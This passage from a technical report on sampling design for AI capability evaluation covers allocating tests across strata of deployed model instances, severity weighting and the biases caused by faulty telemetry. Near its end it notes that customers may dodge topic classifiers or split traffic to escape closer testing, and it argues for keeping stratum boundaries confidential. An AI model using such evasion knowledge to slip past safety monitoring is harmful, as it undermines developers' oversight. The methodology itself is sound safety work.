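| A | 0.1% | 0.1% | 380 | 330 | 325 |
| B | 0.5% | 4% | 218 | 526 | 475 |
| C | 2% | 0.5% | 193 | 84 | 104 |
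| D | 8% | 1% | 140 | 45 | 66 |
| E | 20% | 1% | 69 | 15 | 30 |
| Standard error, intrusion | | | 0.184 | 0.241 | 0.214 |
| Standard error, fraud | | | 0.269 | 0.212 | 0.214 |

Using either capability's best allocation raises the other's standard error by 27 to 31 percent. The allocation in the last column gives both the same precision, with almost no loss of precision for fraud.

Chromy (1987), in *Design Optimization With Multiple Objectives*, provides a way to find such allocations. The evaluator sets the largest acceptable variance V*_k for each capability k, and the algorithm finds the cheapest sample that satisfies every limit. Let V_kh be the stratum's contribution to the variance before dividing by n_h, which is (N_h / N)² S_h² calculated for capability k, and let c_h be the cost of testing one instance:

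1. Give every capability a multiplier λ_k of 1.
2. Set n_h = √(Σ λ_k V_kh / c_h), where the sum runs over the capabilities.
3. Calculate the variance V_k that this allocation would give for each capability.
4. Multiply each λ_k by (V_k / V*_k)².
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until every variance is within its limit and every capability with a positive multiplier is exactly at its limit.

The next allocation gives more weight to capabilities that missed their limits and less to those with precision to spare. Some multipliers shrink to zero because meeting the other limits already gives those capabilities enough precision.

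Chromy's example has three variance limits. Meeting each one alone would cost 38.98, 31.08 and 38.98 units, while one design that meets all three costs 40.15. The middle limit does not affect the solution. Similarly, in the illustrative fleet, a standard error of 0.2 points requires about 850 instances for intrusion alone and about 1,120 for fraud alone, but about 1,150 are enough for both. Averaging the two Neyman allocations would require about 1,270.

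Bethel (1989), in *Sample allocation in multivariate surveys*, expresses the solution through similar multipliers, scaled here to add up to 1, which show how each limit affects the total cost. If α_k is the scaled multiplier for capability k, making its standard error limit 1 percent stricter raises the total cost by about 2α_k percent. In the example, α is about 0.19 for intrusion and 0.81 for fraud, so a 1 percent stricter limit raises the total cost by about 0.4 percent for intrusion and 1.6 percent for fraud. A developer over budget would save much more by relaxing the fraud limit than by relaxing the intrusion limit by the same percentage.

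The survey statistician Leslie Kish preferred to fix the budget first and look for the best compromise within it. Chromy objected that a compromise between opposing aims may satisfy neither, and that a client should choose one aim or find more money. Kish's approach suits a developer with a release date and a fixed number of tests, but that developer can still use Chromy's algorithm to find which requirements the budget cannot meet. Statistical agencies still use these methods. For example, the software that Bombelli and Sacco used for Italian business surveys uses Bethel's algorithm to compare possible strata.

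### Whether severity belongs in the weights

The fleet-wide rate counts every exceedance equally, although some could do far more harm than others. An adapter that serves 50,000 people can affect more users than a private memory, and help with a biological weapon is worse than flattery. These differences are a reason to include severity in the weights. In Hait, a target population's weights can represent policy priorities as well as population shares, so they can include severity. If q_h is the severity-adjusted weight of stratum h, the best allocation is n_h ∝ q_h S_h.

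Severity weights are judgments, and people will disagree about them. Suppose a developer counts each exceedance in D or E ten times. The best allocation for the weighted figure gives these strata 725 of the 1,000 tests and A only 132. The standard error of the ordinary rate then rises from 0.184 to 0.281 points, slightly higher than a simple random sample would give. Anyone who rejects the factor of ten gets a poor estimate of the quantity they care about. A single weighted score can also stay the same while severe exceedances become more common and mild ones rarer.

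Reporting severity separately is the better default. The evaluator can publish the ordinary rate along with rates for each severity level, and anyone can apply their own weights to the stratum results. The evaluator can still use severity to decide how many tests to run, by setting a stricter variance limit for the most dangerous capability or a minimum number of tests for strata that serve many users. These choices affect precision without changing what the headline percentage means.

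Fixed weights make sense when they measure something concrete, such as the number of users. The developer can then report the share of users affected alongside the share of instances. If users per instance vary widely within a stratum, the calculation needs each tested instance's user count, not just the stratum average.

A developer may also want to show that a weighted rate stays below a limit under several plausible sets of weights. If it fixes the list of sets in advance and claims success only when every set passes, it can test each one at the full 5 percent error level. Hait traces this result to a classical principle of testing. If the developer instead chooses the weights after seeing the results, it needs guarantees for the individual strata, which make the intervals wider.

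### Matching the allocation to the aim

The table applies each choice to 1,000 tests in the illustrative fleet. The last two columns refer to the original capability, intrusion.

| Aim | Allocation | Tests in A, B, C, D, E | Standard error (points) | Exceedances found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise fleet-wide rate | Neyman | 380, 218, 193, 140, 69 | 0.184 | 30 |
| Low, safe upper limit | Half by size, half Neyman | 540, 199, 137, 85, 39 | 0.196 | 19 |
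| As many repairs as possible | Highest-rate stratum first | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1,000 | No fleet-wide estimate | 200 |
| Repairs and a fleet-wide rate | 400 tests in E, Neyman for the rest | 245, 141, 124, 90, 400 | 0.222 | 91 |
| Set precision in C, D and E | Floors, Neyman for the rest | 281, 161, 196, 184, 178 | 0.196 | 55 |
| Balance between fleet and stratum figures, rates unknown | Square root of stratum size | 460, 234, 156, 95, 55 | 0.188 | 23 |
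| Equal precision for intrusion and fraud | Chromy's or Bethel's method | 325, 475, 104, 66, 30 | 0.214 | 16 |

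## When strata rest on unreliable telemetry

The strata in the illustrative fleet depend on telemetry, the usage data that a product records automatically, such as message counts, topic labels and account details. If an error in these records puts an instance in the wrong stratum, the estimate becomes less precise but not biased, as long as the evaluator keeps the original weights. A wrong stratum count, a wrongly changed weight or a missing instance can bias the estimate, and running more tests does not remove that bias.

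### Misfiled instances

Suppose stratum E (heavy use, large tenants) has 1,000 instances, and faulty records misclassify 200 of them as stratum A (light use). Of those 200, 40 exceed the threshold, the same 20 percent as in the rest of E. In the records, A now has 70,200 instances with 110 exceedances, and E has 800 with 160.

As with any poor choice of strata, the estimate stays unbiased, because the 380 tests in A are still a random sample of the 70,200 instances on its list and the lists together still cover the whole fleet. Upper limits that use only the recorded strata are also still valid, but a limit based on a firm prior belief that light users rarely exceed the threshold may not be.

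Misfiling 0.2 percent of the fleet does reduce precision. With Neyman allocation, the variance rises by about 19 percent and the standard error from 0.184 to 0.201 percentage points. A misfiled exceedance found in A represents about 185 instances and adds 0.185 points to the estimate, whereas one correctly filed in E represents about 14 instances. About one sample in five contains a misfiled exceedance. The others miss all 40, so their estimates are on average 0.04 points too low. Changing the allocation hardly helps, since even the best one for the faulty strata leaves the variance 17 percent higher than with correct records.

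How far and in which direction instances move matters more than how many move. The next table compares several errors under the same allocation.

| Error in the records | Misfiled instances | Rise in variance |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy users at large tenants (E) filed as light users (A) | 200 | 19% |
| Light users (A) filed as heavy users at large tenants (E) | 200 | 1.5% |
| Topic labels wrong for 10% of C and 5% of B | 1,700 | 1.5% |
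| The same, but the mislabeled part of C holds half of C's exceedances | 1,700 | 9% |

A light user placed in E gets a small weight and probably does not exceed the threshold. Confusing B with C does little harm because their rates and weights are similar, unless the mislabeled instances are unusually dangerous.

The US Internal Revenue Service has measured stratification errors in its own records. It samples corporate tax returns under Neyman allocation, at rates from 0.35 percent for the smallest companies to 100 percent for the largest. Mulrow and Jones, in *Sampling Administrative Records*, report that 3,449 of about 83,500 returns sampled for 1985 were in the wrong stratum. Added digits caused three quarters of these errors, most often because someone had entered dollars and cents as whole dollars, which makes a company look a hundred times larger. Most of the errors therefore overstated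 a company's size, which does little harm. In the top stratum, where the agency took every return, 2,106 returns belonged in lower strata, and their only effect was extra processing work. Errors would do more harm to a developer whose records tend to understate usage, because heavily used instances would fall into strata sampled at low rates.

*Sampling in a Government Statistical System* (1953), a lecture by the American statistician W. Edwards Deming, explains that errors in old censuses and city directories need not bias a sample designed using them, but the sample has to be larger.

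### Changing the weight of a misfiled exceedance

An evaluator who investigates an exceedance in stratum A may discover that the instance belongs to a large tenant with years of use. Moving the instance to E and giving it E's weight biases the estimate downward. The weight has to match the instance's chance of selection, which depended on its recorded stratum rather than its true one.

In the example, 69 tests represent the 800 instances on E's list, so each has a weight of about 12. A misfiled exceedance has a 380 in 70,200 chance of entering the sample. If it then counts as 12 instances instead of 185, its average contribution to the estimated total is 0.06 instead of 1. The 40 misfiled exceedances together add only 2.5, and the estimated rate averages 0.72 percent when the true rate is 0.76 percent. The evaluator can still correct the label in the data, for example to estimate how many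 exceedances occur at large tenants, as long as each instance keeps the weight with which it entered the sample.

Other corrections can push the estimate up. Mulrow and Woodburn, in *An Investigation of Stratification Errors*, built an artificial population of 25,000 corporate tax records and misfiled 1, 3 or 5 percent of them by adding or dropping two digits. They drew 100 samples and compared three treatments, all of which corrected the amounts themselves:

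- Keeping the original strata and weights gave an estimate of total assets within 0.03 percent of the truth when 3 percent of the records were misfiled.
- Moving the misfiled returns to their true strata, and changing each population count by the number of sampled returns that moved, gave an estimate 3.9 percent too high. In the upper strata the bias reached almost 80 percent.
- Moving the returns and changing the counts by their weights gave an estimate 0.7 percent too high.

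The second treatment removes the misfiled companies found in the sample from the stratum's count but leaves in the misfiled companies that were not sampled. For example, a stratum has 100 companies on its list, 40 of which do not belong there, and a sample of 50 contains 20 of those 40. Moving the 20 leaves 30 companies in the sample and 80 in the count, so each remaining company gets a weight of about 2.7 (80/30). The stratum has only 60 true members, so the weight should be 2 (60/30).

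Keeping the original weights matters most when the errors depend on the outcome. *Survey design and analysis considerations when utilizing misclassified sampling strata* (Mitani, Mercaldo and colleagues, 2021) examines a hospital survey stratified by the race and ethnicity in patients' health records. The records matched how respondents described themselves for 94 percent of those recorded as white, but only 53 percent of those recorded as Hispanic and 28 percent of those recorded as "other". The error rates also differed by whether patients trusted the healthcare system, which was the outcome under study.

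In simulations with these error rates, 95 percent confidence intervals based on the original weights contained the true value 92 to 95 percent of the time. Without weights, coverage fell as low as 13 percent. Including the recorded group as a control variable reduced coverage to zero for two of the groups. When the errors did not depend on the outcome, all three analyses were unbiased and the unweighted one was the most precise. Even with poor labels, oversampling the small groups and using the correct weights gave a standard error for Hispanic patients about half that of a simple random sample.

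A developer should expect telemetry errors to depend on the outcome being measured. For example, customers who use an assistant to plan network intrusions may avoid the words that a topic classifier detects, in which case the instances with the most misleading records are also the most likely to exceed the threshold.

### Wrong stratum counts

Let W_h = N_h / N be the true share of the fleet in stratum h, and Ŵ_h the share that the evaluator uses. The sample from each stratum gives p_h on average, so the estimate averages Σ Ŵ_h p_h, while the true rate is Σ W_h p_h. The difference is the bias:

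Bias = Σ (Ŵ_h − W_h) p_h

Both sets of shares add up to 1, so subtracting P from every p_h leaves the bias unchanged. A wrong count therefore matters only for strata whose rates are far from the fleet-wide rate. Moving 1,000 instances between A and B in the records changes the estimate by 0.004 percentage points.

The same error in E is serious. Suppose 1,000 light users have become heavy users at large tenants, so E now has 2,000 instances and A has 69,000. Suppose also that the newcomers exceed the threshold as often as the rest of E. The evaluator draws the sample from the current list but takes the shares from a three-month-old dashboard. The bias is (0.01 − 0.02) × 20% + (0.70 − 0.69) × 0.1%, or about −0.2 percentage points. The true rate is 0.96 percent, but the estimate averages 0.76 percent. The bias is slightly larger than the standard error with 1,000 tests and more than twice as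 large with 4,000, so the larger budget would mainly make the evaluator more confident in a wrong figure.

The estimate in this example is biased because the evaluator mixed two lists. If the evaluator had drawn the sample from the old list and used the old counts, the instances that had since become heavy users would be in the wrong stratum, but the estimate would still be unbiased. Mulrow and Woodburn describe an apparent conflict between Deming, who held that out-of-date classifications are normal and need no correction, and Cochran, who showed that inexact weights bias the estimate. The two are compatible because Deming's advice applies to the labels that place instances in strata, while Cochran's result applies to the counts used to calculate the weights.

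An instance that appears twice on the sampling list has twice the chance of selection, so the evaluator should remove the duplicate before the draw or halve the instance's weight.

Errors that stay the same from round to round do less harm to trends. *Evaluating the accuracy of growth rates in the presence of classification errors* (Scholtus, van Delden and Burger, 2019) examines turnover by industry in the Netherlands. If wrong industry codes inflate or deflate turnover by the same percentage in two quarters, the error largely cancels when one quarter is divided by the other. Likewise, if wrong counts lower a fleet's estimated rate by a fifth in both rounds of testing, the ratio between the rounds is still about right. But if a developer improves its topic classifier between rounds, the estimated rate may change for reasons unrelated to the instances.

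### Instances missing from the frame

If M instances are missing from the list and have an exceedance rate of p_M, the rate for the whole fleet is

(N P + M p_M) / (N + M)

where N and P refer to the listed instances. The sample estimates P, so the estimate is off by M / (N + M) times the difference between P and p_M. Suppose the illustrative fleet has 5,000 further instances that never reached the list, and 5 percent of them exceed the threshold. The true rate is then 0.96 percent. Testing all 100,000 listed instances would still give 0.76 percent.

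No allocation can correct for instances missing from the list. If the developer knows how many are missing, it can calculate bounds on the true rate. With 5,000 missing, the rate is between 0.72 percent, if none of them exceeds the threshold, and 5.5 percent, if all of them do. With 1,000 missing, it is between 0.75 and 1.7 percent. The range is wide even when 99 percent of the fleet is on the list, because the exceedance rate is so low. A report should therefore state that its estimate covers only the listed instances and give the number known to be missing.

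### How the records go wrong

An account is often a poor guide to who or what is using a model. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 6.12 billion requests made between April 2025 and April 2026 by 314,970 users of a platform that runs both public models and customers' private ones. Most users made few requests and used few models, while a small number sent very many requests to a wide range of models. The paper suggests that these heavy users may be automated applications, or proxies or routers that pass on requests from elsewhere. For one popular model, many users became active at about the same time, possibly because related accounts were splitting traffic to stay under the platform's limits. These explanations are guesses based on traffic patterns, and nobody has confirmed who the users were.

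How this affects a sample depends on where the memory is, because instances with different memories or weights are separate. The table gives some common cases.

| What happens | What the records show | Effect on the sample |
|---|---|---|
| A router stores its own users' memories and adds them to each request | One very active account | Perhaps thousands of instances missing |
| One customer has 50 accounts, each with its own memory | 50 small tenants | Volume correct, tenant size wrong |
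| 50 accounts share one adapter | 50 instances | One instance listed 50 times |
| A user deletes the memory but the log keeps the old total | Heavy use | Misfiled upward, little precision lost |
| A user copies an old memory into a new account | Light use | Misfiled downward, more precision lost |
| A customer has logging turned off and the software reads the blank as zero | Light use | Misfiled downward, more precision lost |

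Even detailed logs may lack the trait that the evaluator needs. Nixon and colleagues had the time, user, model and length of every request, but no text and no record of which requests belonged to the same conversation. For one analysis, they had to infer each request's previous turn. They searched the user's ten previous requests for those sent to the same model with a combined input and output shorter than the new request's input, then chose the closest fit. A developer with only such logs would have to guess the number of retained interactions in a similar way. The platform also did not start logging the number of input tokens reused from earlier requests until the last two months of the year. When a usage field starts late, older instances can look emptier than they are.

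Some customers have records for one trait but not another. Chatterji and colleagues, for instance, had task labels for 973 of the 1,764 organizations with usable job titles, partly because their classifier was available only from late October 2025.

Topic labels resemble the industry codes in a business register. Scholtus and colleagues list several reasons why those codes are wrong. The register may combine the wrong legal entities into one business, someone may make an error at registration, a business may change its activity without reporting it, or the information about a business's main activity may be inaccurate. Most businesses keep their code until new information arrives, so the errors last. An assistant that moved from invoices to network security could likewise keep its old label if the developer classifies each account only once.

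A stratum's total can be nearly correct even when many of its labels are wrong. Scholtus and colleagues describe labeling errors with a table of probabilities p_gh, the chance that a unit from true class g is recorded in class h. In the illustrative fleet, suppose a classifier misses 10 percent of the 8,000 instances in C and wrongly assigns to C 5 percent of the 18,000 in B. The recorded size of C is then 7,200 + 900 = 8,100, only 100 above the true size, although 900 of its members do not belong and 800 true members are missing. Average accuracy can also mislead. In the health-record survey, labels were good for the largest group but poor for some of the small groups that the survey was most intended to reach.

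Some operators may also have a reason to look small. Usage limits and prices already encourage customers to split their traffic, and a developer that tests or restricts heavy users more closely would add another incentive. Splitting traffic causes the more harmful kind of error, in which dangerous instances end up in a stratum with a large weight. This risk is one argument for keeping the stratum boundaries confidential.

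### Remedies and what they cost

#### Less extreme sampling fractions

The simplest protection is to test more of the light users than Neyman's formula suggests, which reduces the weight of any exceedance misfiled among them. The compromise allocation, half by size and half by Neyman's formula, gives A 540 tests instead of 380 and lowers that weight from 185 to 130. The next table gives the standard error in percentage points as more of E's 1,000 instances are misfiled in A.

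| Instances from E filed in A | Neyman | Half by size, half Neyman |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.184 | 0.196 |
| 200 | 0.201 | 0.205 |
| 400 | 0.217 | 0.215 |
| 600 | 0.233 | 0.225 |

The compromise is slightly worse when the records are good and better once a little over 300 of the 1,000 are misfiled. The differences are small either way, so it is a low-risk safeguard against misfiled records.

Statistics Canada considered a fixed minimum for its Workplace and Employee Survey. Bocci and Beaumont (2006), in *Dealing with the Problem of Combined Reports at the Sampling Design Stage*, tried minimum sampling fractions between 0.1 and 0.6 percent for employers with a single location and settled on 0.3 percent, which keeps the weights of these employers below about 333. They found no appreciable gain apart from control of the weights. They also used a formula for how far the estimated total shifts,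 on average, when the sample includes a particular unit i:

Shift = N_h / (N_h − 1) × (w_h − 1) × (y_i − Ȳ_h)

Here w_h is the design weight, y_i is the unit's value and Ȳ_h is the stratum average. For a misfiled exceedance in A, the shift is about 183 instances under Neyman allocation. An evaluator can calculate this shift for every stratum before testing to see where a single bad record could change the estimate most. The Canadian redesign, for example, took as few as three workplaces from some strata of employers with several locations, and in one industry and province the largest possible shift in estimated non-wage benefits became almost twelve times as large.

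#### A stratum for unknowns

Instances with missing records should have their own stratum instead of a default label. Suppose the 200 misfiled instances from E are among 2,000 whose message counts are blank, and the other 1,800 are light users. Software that reads blanks as zero puts all 2,000 in A. A separate stratum would contain about 42 exceedances, a rate of 2 percent, and would get 48 tests with the best allocation. Under that allocation, the variance would be about 5 percent higher than with perfect records, compared with 17 percent if the 2,000 stayed in A.

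The evaluator has to guess the stratum's rate to allocate those tests, but a cautious guess does little harm. The remedy also requires that the developer can test these instances. If a privacy agreement rules out copying a customer's memory, the evaluator has to treat the instance as missing even though it is on the list, and the calculation of extremes applies.

#### Smoothing and trimming the weights

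Weight smoothing adjusts the weights after the sample is drawn. Beaumont (2009), in *A New Approach to Weighting and Inference*, gives an example with 50 sampled businesses. Nine large ones have a weight of 1, and 40 small ones have a weight of 31. Another large business was listed as small, so it also has a weight of 31. Smoothing gives all ten large businesses the average of their weights, (9 × 1 + 31) / 10 = 4. The weights of all 50 businesses still sum to 1,280.

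This is the same calculation as the weighted correction in the tax data, where finding one misfiled return at a sampling rate of 0.35 percent moves 286 returns from one population count to another. In the illustrative fleet, if the sample from A contains one instance that belongs in E, smoothing gives that instance and the 69 from E's list a weight of about 14 each. This reduces the increase in variance from 19 percent to about 5 percent. The estimate remains unbiased because, in this example, the misfiled instances exceed the threshold exactly as often as the rest of E.

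That condition is the method's weakness. Suppose E still has 200 exceedances, but 120 of them are among the 200 misfiled instances, perhaps because those customers hid their usage. Smoothing then treats the misfiled instances as typical of E, and the estimated fleet-wide rate averages 0.67 percent instead of 0.76 percent. Xu, Landsman and Graubard (2021), in *Estimation of Domain Means from Business Surveys*, found something similar in simulations with stratum jumpers, the survey statisticians' name for misfiled units. Smoothed estimates did well when the weights were unrelated to the outcome, but could be markedly biased when they were related.

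Beaumont's results on real data are also mixed. Smoothing reduced the mean squared error by 27 to 69 percent for four of five variables in the Workplace and Employee Survey, but made it about two and a half times as large for the fifth. Winsorizing, which pulls in only the most extreme weights, increased the error for all five, by 8 to 56 percent.

Trimming can reduce the typical error while making the estimate too low on average. Capping every weight at 100 in the illustrative fleet would reduce the typical error from 0.201 to about 0.169 points, because chance exceedances in A would move the estimate less. But the average estimate would fall from 0.76 to 0.71 percent, and it would fall further if more dangerous instances were misfiled. A developer that wants to know whether its fleet is safe should not choose a method whose errors mostly make the fleet look safer than it is. If it reports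 a smoothed or trimmed estimate, it should report the estimate with the original weights alongside it.

#### Post-stratification

Post-stratification adjusts the sample after testing so that it matches the population on a few known traits. ReStore, a website on research methods, describes it as a way to reduce errors from chance and from people who do not respond. The evaluator would group the tested instances by their true stratum and scale the weights so that each group's weights add up to its true size in the fleet.

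If the evaluator knew that the true sizes of A and E were 70,000 and 1,000, post-stratification that kept the original weights in proportion inside each group would reduce the rise in variance from 19 to about 11 percent. Giving every instance in a group the same weight would remove nearly all of the rise, but it relies on the same assumption as smoothing. Both versions need true counts from a source other than the faulty telemetry, such as billing records or the storage system that holds the memories. If those counts are wrong too, post-stratification introduces the bias it was supposed to remove.

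#### Checking a random sample of labels

A label check usually takes much less work than a capability test, so the evaluator can check many more instances than it tests. It might compare the recorded message count with the actual size of the memory or, with the customer's permission, have a person read part of the history.

Rare errors are still hard to measure this way. If the evaluator checks 1,000 random instances on A's list, it can expect to find about three of the 200 that belong in E, with a 6 percent chance of finding none. Finding three would suggest about 210 misfiled instances, with a 95 percent interval from roughly 40 to 620. That estimate is precise enough to choose between allocations but not to correct the counts. Checking the topic labels would give better estimates, because those errors are more common.

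An automatic check of the whole list is better when possible. If the storage system shows that some "light" accounts have large memories, the evaluator can move them to another stratum before drawing the sample without affecting the validity of the estimate. If the evaluator finds errors after the draw, the current round keeps its strata and weights, and the corrected labels go into the list for the next round.

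### Warning signs

Every tested instance comes with a copy of its memory, so the evaluator can compare the copy with the record with little extra work. It should do this for all tested instances, because checking only the exceedances makes it tempting to explain them away one at a time. Samples of 380 from A would contain about one instance from E on average, and about a third would contain none, so finding no errors in the sample does not prove that the list has none.

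Other signs appear in the records themselves:

- **Amounts that are off by a round factor.** The tax agency compared each company's assets with its other entries and with the previous year's return. Mulrow and Jones illustrate this with a made-up company whose assets are $24,985,000 but appear in the file as $249,850. A message count that falls by a factor of 100 or 1,000 between months deserves the same suspicion.
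- **Zeros next to signs of activity.** An account with no recorded messages but a large memory or a large bill probably has missing data.
- **Requests that arrive faster than a person can type.** In the traffic that Nixon and colleagues studied, about half of repeat requests from the same user to the same model came within a tenth of a second. Such an account may be a program or a router with many people behind it.
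- **Accounts that start together and behave alike.** They may belong to one customer.
- **Totals that disagree.** The number of instances on the list should match the number of memories and adapters in storage. A shortfall suggests missing instances, and a surplus suggests duplicates.
- **Counts with a different date from the sample.** The evaluator should save the list used for the draw and take every N_h from that copy.
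- **An estimate that depends on one instance.** A single misfiled exceedance from A can supply a fifth of the estimated total. The evaluator should check its record and report how much it contributes, but leave it in the estimate with its full weight.
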